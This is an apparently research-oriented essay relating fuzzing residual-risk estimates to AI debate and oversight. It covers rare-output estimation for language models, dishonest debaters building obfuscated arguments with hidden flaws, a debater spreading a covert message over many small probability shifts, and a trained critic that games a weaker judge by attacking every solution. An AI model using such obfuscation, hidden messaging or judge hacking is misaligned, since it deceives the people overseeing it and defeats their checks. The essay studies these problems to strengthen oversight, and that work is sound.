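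Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, concluded that methods built for unguided fuzzing systematically and substantially understate the risk in guided fuzzing. An engineer who relied on them might stop a campaign that would need to be orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. This is much worse than the waste that Lee and Böhme found, because the engineer would think the program had been tested far more thoroughly than it had.

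The two findings are compatible because they come from different conditions. Good–Turing overstates the discovery probability when an unguided fuzzer reaches many new blocks in a single try, because it counts each block separately. It understates the probability when a guided fuzzer has become better at finding new code, because it also counts the many tries from before the improvement. Both errors can occur in the same guided run, and they partly cancel.

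Böhme and colleagues proposed two kinds of correction. A reset estimator uses only the data collected since the fuzzer last added a seed, or since it added the last few seeds. A local estimator keeps a separate record for each seed, estimates how likely a mutation of that seed is to find something new, and weights the estimate by how often the fuzzer picks the seed. The local estimator works because the mutations of one seed always come from the same distribution, even though the choice of seeds changes.

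Lee and Böhme tested these corrections on their eight programs with guidance switched on. The reset estimator was too low on every program, typically by a factor of about 2,600. The local estimator was too high by a factor of about 70. Counting tries instead of blocks reduced this to about 33, and on SQLite to a little over 2. The local estimates are too high partly because they assign a large chance of discovery to any seed the fuzzer hasn't mutated yet, and a guided fuzzer keeps adding such seeds.

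In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024), Liyanage, Lee and colleagues used shuffling to predict how fast a guided fuzzer would find new code. They took short stretches of a run, during which the fuzzer had changed relatively little, and shuffled the records in each. A shuffled stretch resembles a short run of an unguided fuzzer, so the usual formulas apply to it. The resulting estimates fell roughly on a straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales, and the researchers extended that line to make their predictions. In week-long runs, the predictions had at most a tenth of the error of a standard formula on four of the five programs tested. Such predictions can help an engineer decide whether to run the fuzzer for another week, but they assume that the line stays straight, and they will be wrong if the fuzzer gets past an obstacle and suddenly reaches a lot of new code.

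### How much code a fuzzer could still reach

Engineers would also like to know how much code a fuzzer could ever cover. They can't use the size of the program, because some code never runs on any input. Methods like Chao's formula can estimate the limit, but the estimates tend to be too low for guided fuzzers.

One proposal is to wait until the number of pieces of code seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. According to the proposal, guidance has little effect by then and the estimates become reliable. Suppose a program has 1,000 paths and every input is equally likely to take any of them. After about 2,000 tries, roughly 271 paths have been seen once, 271 twice and 135 never. At that point, the number seen once is a safe upper limit on the number not yet seen.

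But suppose the program has another 500 paths, each with a probability of one in a trillion. After 2,000 tries, the counts of paths seen once and twice are the same as before, but 635 paths are still missing. So the rule works only if real programs don't have many paths that are much rarer than the rest. Böhme and Falk's results on the rising effort needed to find new bugs suggest, however, that the probabilities of real bugs span many orders of magnitude.

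*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, February 2026) describes a plan to test the rule. It is a registered report, which means that the researchers commit to their methods before they have results. They intend to run AFL++ with and without guidance on real programs and see whether the two estimates agree once the counts are equal. They also plan to generate ten programs in which they know exactly how much code is reachable, and to compare twelve estimators with the true answer in 30 runs per program.

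The generated programs will have a known correct answer, which real programs lack, but they imitate only the branches and loops of real software and leave out the conditions on its data. Those conditions caused much of the difficulty in finding the libwebp bug, which a fuzzer could trigger only by filling several tables correctly. Even a perfect estimate of reachable code wouldn't show whether that code contains a bug.

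### The next try and the existence of a bug

Residual risk is the chance that the same fuzzer finds a bug on its next try, which is different from the chance that the program has a bug. A fuzzer that always runs the same harmless input has a residual risk of zero, even if the program has many bugs.

The literature sometimes blurs this distinction. The Fuzzing Book first defines residual risk correctly, but its summary calls it the probability that an undiscovered bug exists. Böhme argues that testing can show bugs to be "absent with a certain likelihood", but his calculation supports only the weaker claim that at least a certain share of the inputs AFL would generate are harmless.

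Alice's function, 1000 / (x² − 61y² − 1), shows that the residual risk can be tiny even when a program certainly has a bug. If a fuzzer draws x and y at random from the positive 32-bit numbers, only one of the roughly 2⁶⁴ possible pairs causes a division by zero, so the residual risk is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. A more systematic search finds the bug within minutes.

Suppose a fuzzer has a one in a million chance of discovering something new on its next try, and hits a particular bug once in 10¹² tries. Fixing the bug would lower the discovery probability by at most a millionth of its value, which is too little for any estimate to detect. At a thousand tries a second, the fuzzer would need about 32 years on average to find the bug, but an attacker who reads the code might see the mistake in an afternoon and write an input that triggers it on the first try.

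A tiny risk per input can also become a large risk over a campaign. Böhme reported in 2018 that OSS-Fuzz generated about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects. If 50 projects had shared those inputs equally, a bug triggered by one in 10¹² of a project's inputs would have appeared about once every five days. A useful report of residual risk therefore specifies the fuzzer, seeds and harness, and how many more inputs that fuzzer or a similar one might try.

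The estimates are most useful for deciding whether to keep running the same search. If the next discovery will probably take a month, an engineer can switch to different seeds, write another harness or try symbolic execution. The new search has its own residual risk, which may be much higher. To estimate how likely the program is to contain a bug, the engineer also needs to know how common such bugs are and how often the search finds them when they exist.

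### Estimating rare outputs of a language model

Researchers face a similar problem with language models, because a model may do something harmful so rarely that it never happens in testing. If it happens once in a billion inputs, testers would have to run ten billion inputs to see it about ten times. But testers can often say exactly which output they are worried about and look for it directly, which is an advantage over fuzzing an unfamiliar program.

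Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this with small transformers, the type of model that underlies most current language models. They specified exactly how likely every possible input was, then compared two kinds of method for estimating how often the model ranks a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next.

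Importance sampling searches for inputs that cause the rare output, tests them much more often than they would normally occur, and then corrects for this. Suppose a model misbehaves only on the four bytes "bad!", and every four-byte sequence is equally likely, so the true probability of misbehavior is 2⁻³². A tester could generate inputs in which each byte is correct half the time and otherwise picked at random from the wrong values. On average, one input in 16 is then "bad!", so the tester multiplies each hit by 16 × 2⁻³². If 160 tries contain 10 hits, the estimate is (10/160) × 16 × 2⁻³² = 2⁻³², the true probability.

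This works only if the tester has found the inputs that matter. If the model also misbehaves on "evil", the estimate will almost certainly be half the true probability, because the tester's method produces "evil" only about once in 70 billion tries and the tester makes only 160. Importance sampling can therefore measure the probability of a known kind of failure very efficiently and still miss an unknown kind completely.

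Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, records the scores it gives to possible next tokens, and uses them to estimate how often a particular token would score highest. As a simplified example, suppose a token's score is on average 12 points below the highest competing score, and the difference has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the difference follows a bell curve, the token scores highest only when the difference is at least six standard deviations above its average, which happens about once in a billion inputs. The tester can calculate this without finding such an input. But the estimate relies on the shape of the curve far from anything observed, and the scores of a model that responds to one unusual phrase may not follow a bell curve.

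In Wu and Hilton's experiments, importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both were more accurate than running random inputs. The experiments don't show which of the two is better for large models, where finding the right inputs may be much harder. Wu and Hilton argue that stronger guarantees about a model's worst behavior require better methods.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem for outputs that occur between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Its method, GA-AMLS, searches among the model's internal activations instead of among texts. The final layer's activations determine which token scores highest, so each token corresponds to a region of possible activations. The method estimates how likely an ordinary input is to produce activations in a given token's region. A search among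 activations is more likely to show partial progress than a search among texts, because activations can change gradually, whereas changing one word of a text can alter its meaning completely.

A company that releases a model also needs to know what will happen when millions of people use it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses this with extreme-value statistics, which uses a small sample to estimate the largest values to expect in a much bigger one, such as the highest flood in a century. Similar methods can help with fuzzers that look for large differences between two runs of a program, because the largest differences found so far give some evidence of how large the next ones might be.

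*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses each test question's chance of producing a harmful behavior to predict the highest chance among many more questions. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 test questions have at least a one in a million chance, and one has at least a one in 100,000 chance. If the number of questions keeps falling tenfold for each tenfold increase in the chance, about one question in a million has at least a 1% chance. A test with 1,000 questions would probably not produce the behavior, but asking that one question a few times after release could.

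The forecast depends on the pattern continuing and on people's questions resembling the test questions. The researchers suggest checking, for each behavior, whether the fitted curve describes the highest values, and adding estimates of uncertainty. They hope that past questions will often represent future ones, but this is less likely when someone is deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. They also discuss searching directly for questions that cause the behavior, which would provide better evidence about that case but depends on how good the search is.

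### Applying the estimates to a debater

Trainers could use Good–Turing to estimate the chance that Bob's next objection will be a new kind. Suppose they freeze his training, have him write 1,000 objections to one argument, and sort these into kinds. If 40 kinds appear exactly once, the chance is about 40/1,000, or 4%. Adaptive bias isn't a problem as long as Bob writes each objection separately and doesn't learn from the earlier ones.

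Objections are harder to sort into kinds than program runs are. If the trainers count any difference in wording as a new kind, nearly every objection will be unique and the estimate will be close to 100%. If they sort all objections into "the data are wrong" and "the conclusion doesn't follow", the estimate will soon be zero. For the discovery probability to be an upper limit on the chance of a refutation, they also have to count a valid objection as new even when it resembles earlier invalid ones, as engineers do with a crash on an old path, and this requires someone to recognise that the objection is valid.

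If the trainers know a refutation, they can also estimate how likely Bob is to write it, even if he never has. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens gives the chance that the model writes that text. If a refutation has 50 tokens and Bob gives each a probability of 0.5, he has a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing exactly those words. But he could express the same point in a huge number of other ways, so his chance of making it could be far higher. An estimate would have to cover all those versions, much as a tester of the "bad!" model would have to include "evil".

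## Flaws that an opponent has made hard to find

Most software bugs, including the one fuzzers missed in FFmpeg, are accidents, and many are easy to find. A dishonest debater, however, can choose which argument to make, so it can avoid those with obvious flaws. It can do this without knowing where the flaw in its chosen argument is. A critic that catches 90% of accidental errors might therefore catch almost none of the flaws it meets in a debate.

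### Long arguments that neither side can fault

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems in which people played the AI systems and the judges knew less physics than the debaters. Some dishonest debaters dodged questions, or used an ambiguous word and decided later what it had meant. The researchers changed the rules to stop this. For example, they let a debater question a member of the opposing team who had seen the debate only up to the ambiguous statement, which exposed later changes in its meaning.

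The new rules didn't stop obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that such an argument's conclusion is false, but only a few of its many steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound, and the judge can't easily tell the two situations apart.

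Sound arguments in these debates were often long and fragile too. The researchers show one that had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. The largest disagreement about any of its simplest claims was over whether it was certain or 96% likely. To side with the honest debater on such claims, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure, which is hard for someone new to the subject.

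As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, someone could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. But according to the discussion below their post, they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

### How to build one

Barnes and Christiano show how to construct a hard-to-find flaw in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that, as far as anyone knows, is equally likely to be true or false, and claims both that A is true and that A implies F. Her first claim is wrong if A is false, and her second is wrong if A is true, because a true statement can't imply a false one. Logicians count "A implies F" as true whenever A is false, so exactly one claim is wrong.

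Alice can now defend each claim with two more, using new statements B and C that are also equally likely to be true or false. Writing ⇒ for "implies", she makes these four claims:

| Claim | Wrong only if |
|---|---|
| B ⇒ A | A is false and B is true |
| (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | A is false and B is false |
| C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A is true and C is true |
| (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four claims is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one. After 14 rounds of splitting, Alice has 16,384 claims, only one of which is wrong.

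A judge would probably be suspicious of claims like these, so in an ordinary debate Alice needs claims that sound relevant. She looks for a claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues for it, uses it to support her answer, and repeats. Eventually she either is defending a true claim or has collected enough false ones to make her answer look well supported.

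### A "proof" that RSA-2048 has no factors

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes, published as a challenge. Nobody has publicly factored it, but fast tests show that it isn't prime. Suppose two debaters argue about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. Bob says it does, citing such a test and giving a proof that the test is reliable. Alice picks a number X and makes two claims: RSA-2048 has no such factor below X, and it has none above X.

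Bob knows that at least one of these claims is wrong, but if Alice chose X well, he has no idea which. Suppose she keeps splitting the range this way. If Bob could always pick a half that contains a factor, he would find one after about a thousand choices and so factor RSA-2048. Meanwhile, Alice can say that some step in Bob's proof must be wrong, though she doesn't know which.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate. The two arguments look very different, and Bob might convince the judge that checking his proof is much easier than factoring the number. If so, Alice's failure to find a mistake in his proof is evidence that the proof is correct, while Bob's failure to find a factor means very little. His proof may also be short enough to check in full. They consider the physics arguments more worrying because those are harder to distinguish from honest ones. An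 expert may feel that Alice's approach to a problem is needlessly messy, but that feeling comes from having solved many such problems and is hard to turn into an argument for a judge who hasn't.

### What random checks can find

Suppose Alice's argument has 10,000 steps and Bob can have 100 of them checked:

| Wrong steps | How Bob chooses | Chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 steps at random | 1% |
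| 500 | 100 steps at random | 99.4% |
| 1 | Always picks the half with the wrong step | 100%, after 14 choices |

The second row applies if Alice's conclusion can be false only when at least 5% of the steps (500) are wrong. If it is false, random checks will almost certainly find a wrong step. If a single wrong step can make the conclusion false, Bob would have to check 9,500 steps for a 95% chance of finding it.

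Neither kind of random checking needs a debate. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone able to check enough steps could have the debaters write out their arguments and run an automatic checker over them. Debate is much more efficient only if Bob can tell which half of the argument is wrong at each split, because 14 choices then replace thousands of checks. Obfuscation takes this ability away, and if Bob has to guess at every split, his chance of reaching the flawed step is 2⁻¹⁴, or about 0.006%.

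Bob succeeds only if he picks the right half in all 14 choices. If he picks correctly 90% of the time, he succeeds in 23% of debates, which would be enough for training because a few debates would usually contain a success. If he picks correctly 60% of the time, he succeeds in only about one debate in 1,300.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters can reliably defend only arguments that are small compared with the computing power used in training, or that stay correct unless many steps are wrong. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments.

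### Programs hardened against fuzzing

The closest case in software is a program that its developers have deliberately made hard to fuzz. Attackers also use fuzzers, so a developer may want to slow down their fuzzing once a program is released. Two research projects from 2019, Fuzzification and AntiFuzz, built tools to do this.

*A Survey of Network Protocol Fuzzing* (2024) describes two common ways to make a program harder to fuzz. The first adds fake paths to the program, which a coverage-guided fuzzer counts as new coverage and wastes time exploring. The second adds delays to the code that handles errors. Ordinary users rarely trigger this code, but a fuzzer triggers it constantly because most mutated inputs are malformed. Suppose a normal run takes 1 millisecond, the program rejects nine out of ten of the fuzzer's inputs, and the delay adds 50 milliseconds to each rejection. The fuzzer's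 average run then takes 46 milliseconds, so it tries only 1/46 as many inputs in the same time.

Another method targets the emulator that many fuzzers use to run programs written for other processors. *Automatically Locating ARM Instructions Deviation between Real Devices and CPU Emulators* (2021) found instructions that work on real ARM chips but fail in the emulator QEMU, and inserted them into three libraries. Over 24 hours of fuzzing, coverage increased for the normal versions but not for the altered ones. This protection should fail if the attacker fuzzes on a real ARM device.

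*Chaff Bugs* (2018) describes a prototype that adds thousands of bugs to large programs. The bugs look exploitable but aren't, so an attacker wastes time examining them. Alice could similarly fill an argument with small mistakes that don't affect her conclusion. Bob would find plenty to object to and might use up his turns before reaching the mistake that matters.

Fuzzers can be adapted to counter some of these tricks. The survey describes a 2020 method by Wang and colleagues that prioritizes inputs that reach code with risky memory operations, so fake paths distract the fuzzer less. Bob could likewise concentrate on steps that would change the conclusion if they were wrong. That would help him ignore harmless mistakes, but it wouldn't help him find the one wrong step in an argument where every step matters.

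A software company can fuzz its own program before adding the protection, but Bob never gets an unprotected version of Alice's argument. The designers of a debate have one advantage over an attacker, though, because they can restrict the kinds of argument Alice may use.

### Requiring Alice to write out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, requires Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob can go through the steps one by one, so he doesn't have to guess which half contains the mistake. He points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The paper proves that the honest side can win without much more computation than solving the problem takes, and that the number of human judgements needed doesn't grow with the length of the computation.

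The protocol also addresses the long simulation from the 2018 paper, in which Alice could choose the "random" results. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out the version for computations that use randomness and for judges whose answers vary. Alice states the probability of each result, and both debaters supply a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two numbers and uses the fractional part of the sum to pick the result, so neither debater can control it. If Bob thinks one of Alice's probabilities is wrong, the judge estimates that probability by sampling.

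The number of human judgements can be fixed and still be large. In this version, the judge samples 192 × d² × log 100 human judgements, where d is at least 150, so it needs at least about 20 million. One is enough if human judgements don't vary. Proofs like this often use far larger numbers than practice would require, but the theorem doesn't show how few would be enough.

The greater difficulty is the length of the argument. An AI system can easily write out 10,000 steps, but breaking a hard question down into steps that anyone can judge may take far more steps than the system could ever write. Li and colleagues call the running time infeasible in most cases.

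*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a judge has to read. Suppose Alice writes down the output of every gate in a circuit with about a million logic gates. Bob uses 20 bits to name a gate he says is wrong, and the judge reads those bits and three more, for the gate's output and its two inputs. But this theorem, like the 2018 one, assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't solve the problem of finding the wrong gate.

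### Making Alice find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to avoid writing out the whole argument. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that the subclaims are true, separately and in combination. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge.

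Alice earns a reward in each round if she correctly says whether Bob's probability was too high or too low. In the last round, human judgement decides whether she is right. In earlier rounds, the protocol compares Bob's probability for a claim with the probability implied by his new estimates for its subclaims. Alice now has to find a mistake in Bob's probabilities, whereas before Bob had to find the flaw in her argument. If neither of them can locate the flaw, Bob wins.

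Suppose Alice makes a claim that is true only if all ten of its subclaims are true. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the claim is false and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low. If a person then judges that subclaim, she gains 0.1 when it is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Nine gains of 0.1 cancel one loss of 0.9, so on average she gains nothing from the obfuscation.

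The paper proves that an honest Alice earns at least a certain average reward against any Bob, provided that she can answer all her subclaims and her argument meets a condition called stability. It also proves that, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to roughly what her share of correct answers would earn. Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, as long as each split has few subclaims. The bound on his computation includes a factor of 2³ᵍ, where g is the number of subclaims per split, so the factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

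The second guarantee is that a good strategy for Bob exists, not that training will find it. The proof constructs the strategy by repeatedly correcting Bob's probabilities with the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he has time to adapt to her current strategy. The guarantee also covers only the average over many questions, so Alice could still get away with a lie on some of them.

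### When the conclusion depends on every step

An argument is ρ-stable if small doubts about its subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, even if the mistakes are related. For Alice's earlier claim that two thirds of all papers support her, ρ is 4, because a lie requires at least a quarter of those papers to be wrong. When ten subclaims must all be true, ρ is 10, because if each has a 10% chance of being wrong and no two are ever wrong together, the conclusion is certain to be wrong.

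Stability matters because a dishonest Bob can use the same numbers as the honest one. Suppose Alice's claim is true and so are all ten subclaims. Bob again says that the claim is false and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the claim but only ten percentage points off on any subclaim. With a hundred subclaims, he need only be one point off on each. Alice earns very little by correcting him.

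If an argument isn't stable, an honest Bob can still beat a false claim, but an honest Alice may lose with a true one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when both rest on unstable arguments. Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer, and training should teach her to use it. If she has none, the debate rejects her answer even if it is correct. The current version of their paper corrects a mistake in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

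Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement, since people should distrust a conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgements all being right. That seems reasonable for a question about what most studies show. But many claims about safety depend on every part. A program has no vulnerabilities only if none of its functions has one, and a plan is safe only if none of its steps causes a disaster. For mathematical claims, they suggest requiring proofs in Lean, but most research plans can't be checked that way.

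### Follow-up and criticism in 2026

In October 2026, Li and colleagues, all of whom had worked on the prover-estimator paper, proposed a simpler protocol. Alice states which of her subclaims are true. If her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in them, Bob can point this out and she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there. Bob doesn't have to know or even suspect which subclaims are false.

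If Alice's answer is wrong, this catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. Suppose every claim rests on 99 subclaims, ρ is 4 and there are three rounds. The full argument has 99³ = 970,299 basic claims, but each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing her, so 200 debates will expose her at least once about 96% of the time. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one holds for each question separately, and Bob can use the same strategy whatever Alice does.

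Li and colleagues also prove that when human judgements are a protocol's only source of information about human judgement, finding a flaw reliably takes on the order of ρᵈ of them. For an argument that splits in two at every step and requires both halves to be true, ρ is 2. With 14 rounds, ρᵈ is 16,384, the total number of basic steps, so finding a flaw reliably in an obfuscated argument of this kind takes roughly as many judgements as there are basic steps. Bob can still do much better if he knows enough about the subject to recognise the wrong half, but the protocol can't guarantee that he will.

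In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question whether a second AI system is needed at all. They object that debate assumes two systems of equal ability, one of them truthful, and they designed protocols in which a single system proves its answer to a judge. Some of these protocols require that the answer stay the same when a small share of the human judgements behind it are wrong, a condition similar to stability. Others rely on a mathematical structure that human judgement probably doesn't have. Without some such condition, the judge may have to check every judgement, so removing the second system doesn't solve the problem of fragile arguments.

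Holland and colleagues show that Alice can also hide a message by spreading it over many steps. In doubly-efficient debate, she can shift each probability she reports by an amount too small for Bob to challenge successfully. The verdict stays almost as reliable, but together the shifts can convey a message about a different question. In their example, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. They propose letting Bob challenge the average shift over many steps. With 10,000 steps, he could detect a persistent shift 100 times smaller than he could in a single step, but the judge would have to check many more steps to confirm it.

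## What it means when a debater finds no flaw

When Bob examines an argument and finds nothing wrong, the judge should trust the argument more. How much more depends on how often Bob would have found a flaw if there had been one. Trainers can try to measure this detection rate, but the measurements rest on assumptions that a dishonest debater has reason to break.

### How far to update

Suppose 20% of the claims Alice defends are false, Bob never refutes a true claim, and his detection rate is 90%. Of 1,000 claims, 200 are false. Bob refutes 180 of these and misses 20. The unrefuted claims are those 20 and the 800 true ones, so 2.4% of them (20 of 820) are false. If Bob's detection rate is 50%, he misses 100 false claims, and 11% of the unrefuted claims (100 of 900) are false.

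The calculation is simpler in odds. Before the debate, the odds that a claim is false are 1 to 4. If Bob finds nothing, the judge multiplies these odds by Bob's miss rate, the probability that he finds nothing when the claim is false:

odds after = odds before × miss rate.

With a miss rate of 10%, odds of 1 to 4 that a claim is false become 1 to 40 when Bob finds no flaw, which is again a probability of 2.4%. The result also depends on the starting odds. If half of Alice's claims were false, the same miss rate would mean that 9% of the unrefuted claims were false.

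Now suppose Bob makes ten attempts, each with a 50% chance of finding a flaw. If the attempts are independent, all ten miss with probability 1/1,024. The odds that the claim is false then fall to 1 to 4,096, a probability of about 0.02%.

But suppose one false claim in five has a kind of flaw that Bob never finds, such as a contradiction between distant parts of the argument. To keep his overall rate at 50% per attempt, let him find each of the other flaws with a probability of 62.5%. Ten attempts will catch nearly all the other flaws and none of this kind:

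| Attempts without a refutation | False, if attempts are independent | False, if Bob never finds one flaw in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | Practically 0% | 4.8% |

After ten attempts, the blind spot makes the risk about 200 times higher. More attempts by Bob won't reduce it, but a different critic might. If that critic finds half of the flaws that Bob never finds, a single attempt lowers the risk from 4.8% to 2.4%.

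Language models that learned from similar text probably miss many of the same flaws. In *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal measured a judge's recall, or how many cases it classifies correctly. With a large Qwen model as critic and a smaller one as judge, recall was 88% when the critic was right about a solution and 47% when it was wrong. In two other pairs, recall was 25 and 34 percentage points lower when the critic was wrong. Part of the drop occurs because critics make mistakes on harder questions. The judge may copy the critic's mistake or struggle with the same hard question, but either way its own check is least reliable when the critic has failed.

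The critic and judge in each pair came from the same family of models. A reader suggested that such a critic might miss the same errors as the judge. The researchers thought this was likely and planned to test critics from other families.

### A critic that always objects

So far, Bob has either refuted a claim or said nothing. But if training rewards him for winning, he has no reason to say nothing. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiments, early in training Bob often conceded that Alice was right, but later he rarely did, even when he was instructed to confirm correct solutions. If Bob objects whether or not he has found a flaw, the judge can't observe that he found none. It has to decide whether his objection is any good, and anyone relying on the debate sees only the verdict.

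The calculation therefore has to include how often the judge accepts true claims:

odds after = odds before × P(accept | false) / P(accept | true).

Suppose the judge accepts 10% of false claims, but Bob also persuades it to reject 60% of true ones. The odds that an accepted claim is false are then 1/4 × 0.1/0.4 = 1 to 16, a probability of 5.9% instead of 2.4%. If the judge rejects 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones, its acceptance provides no information and the probability stays at 20%.

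Training on debate can improve answers while making verdicts less informative. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to solve competition mathematics problems and criticise solutions before a weaker judge. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, for example as "not sufficient as a proof". In longer debates, it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, although the solver still became more accurate. However, the published curves come from a single training run per method.

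### Planted errors

Trainers can estimate Bob's detection rate by hiding errors in an argument and counting how many he finds. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed this for software in the early 1970s. Suppose trainers plant 50 errors in a long research report, and Bob finds 40 of them, plus 24 errors that were already there. He found 80% of the planted errors. If he also found 80% of the original ones, there were 24/0.8 = 30 original errors, and six remain.

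Fifty planted errors give only a rough estimate. Finding 40 of them is compatible with a true detection rate between about 67% and 89%, which would mean between 27 and 36 natural errors in total. Planting more errors narrows the range, but it doesn't correct the estimate if planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. Bob's results would look the same if he found only 40% of natural errors, in which case he found 24 of 60 and 36 remain.

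Planted errors may well be easier to find than natural ones. A natural error has usually survived its author's own checks, whereas a planted one hasn't been through them and may contradict the text around it. For example, if someone changes a figure in one paragraph, it may no longer match the summary.

Mutation testing automates the planting of errors by making many small changes to a program, as in Marinov and colleagues' study of data structures. A similar tool could change numbers in an argument, swap "more" and "less", or delete a condition. This produces thousands of cases with little effort, but some of the changes do no harm. A critic that rightly ignores those changes appears to have missed an error.

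Such changes also mostly create local errors. A critic that recalculates every number could catch every altered figure in Alice's report on the two hospitals and still miss that she ignored the group sizes.

### Two critics and their overlap

Trainers can also estimate the number of errors without planting any. Suppose Bob finds 30 errors in a report. Another critic, Carol, finds 20, including 12 (40%) of the 30 that Bob found. If she has found 40% of all the errors, the report contains 20/0.4 = 50. The two lists contain 38 different errors, so 12 remain unfound.

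This calculation assumes that Carol is as likely to find an error that Bob missed as one that he found. If some errors are easy for both, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. If the report also contained 50 errors that neither critic could find, their lists and the estimate would stay the same, but 62 errors would remain instead of 12. As with Bob's ten attempts, agreement between the critics gives no information about errors that neither can find. The estimate can also be too high, for example if Bob concentrates on the first half of the report and Carol on the second.

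Planted errors can help test the assumption that two critics search independently. If Carol finds 70% of the planted errors that Bob found but only 20% of those he missed, their searches clearly aren't independent. Trainers can also choose a critic that works differently from Bob, such as a program that recalculates every table or a specialist who reads the argument without seeing his objections. Even a method that is weaker overall can help, as random search did in the REFUTE benchmark.

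### What tests of critics have found

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains arguments with known errors in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. Some errors were planted. For difficult science questions, GPT-4 drafted explanations of wrong answers, and experts rewrote most of them to make the mistakes subtler. The medical errors were natural mistakes by GPT-4, mostly on questions the researchers chose because it got them wrong.

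The tests measured whether critics recognised that an argument was flawed, and whether they named the same error as the experts. When the arguments were about whether a program was correct, human programmers recognised 92% of the flawed ones but named the same error as the experts in only 60%. In the medical test, individual doctors recognised 44% of the flawed answers and named the error in 34% of the cases scored on naming it. GPT-4o was about as good as newer models at recognising flawed science solutions, but much worse at naming the error.

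Bob has to show the judge what is wrong, so his detection rate is closer to the second kind of score. But that score can be too low, because people can disagree about which error matters. Even a model that saw the correct and flawed science solutions side by side agreed with the experts about the first error only 74% of the time. Arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons were especially hard, and human programmers named the error the experts had identified in 26% of them.

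The models in these tests date from early 2025 or before, and almost all of them did better than the individual doctors, so the scores are a poor guide to current critics. The researchers also warn that a deceptive model, or one trained in debate, may make different kinds of mistakes from those in the collection, which is still a concern. They suggest training models to produce hard-to-detect errors, which would bring the test closer to what Bob faces.

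In newer studies, such as those by Elasky and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, critics examine wrong answers that another model gave, so the researchers don't need to plant errors. Elasky and colleagues report that a critic made judges less likely to accept wrong answers, without making them reject more correct ones. Unlike Bob, this critic could agree with the solution. But the researchers could recognise the wrong answers only because they used mathematics, programming and logic problems with known solutions, which trainers would not have for a research plan.

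### Counting Bob's objections during training

A Good–Turing estimate of the chance that Bob's next objection will be new doesn't need an answer key, but it does require Bob to choose every objection independently, in the same way and against the same argument. Ordinary training debates meet none of these conditions, so we can't rely on an estimate calculated from them.

Each update changes how likely Bob is to raise each objection. In fuzzing, this adaptive bias tends to make the estimates too low, but Bob's training could have the opposite effect. Suppose 80 kinds of objection appear exactly once in his first 1,000 debates, which gives an estimate of 8%. He then learns that complaining about missing steps wins, and does so in 995 of his next 1,000 debates. A new estimate from those debates can be at most 0.5%. It may be correct that he will rarely raise a new objection, but only because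 he has stopped looking for other flaws.

Alice also changes during training, so objections from different weeks address different arguments. Within a debate, Bob's second objection depends on how Alice answered his first.

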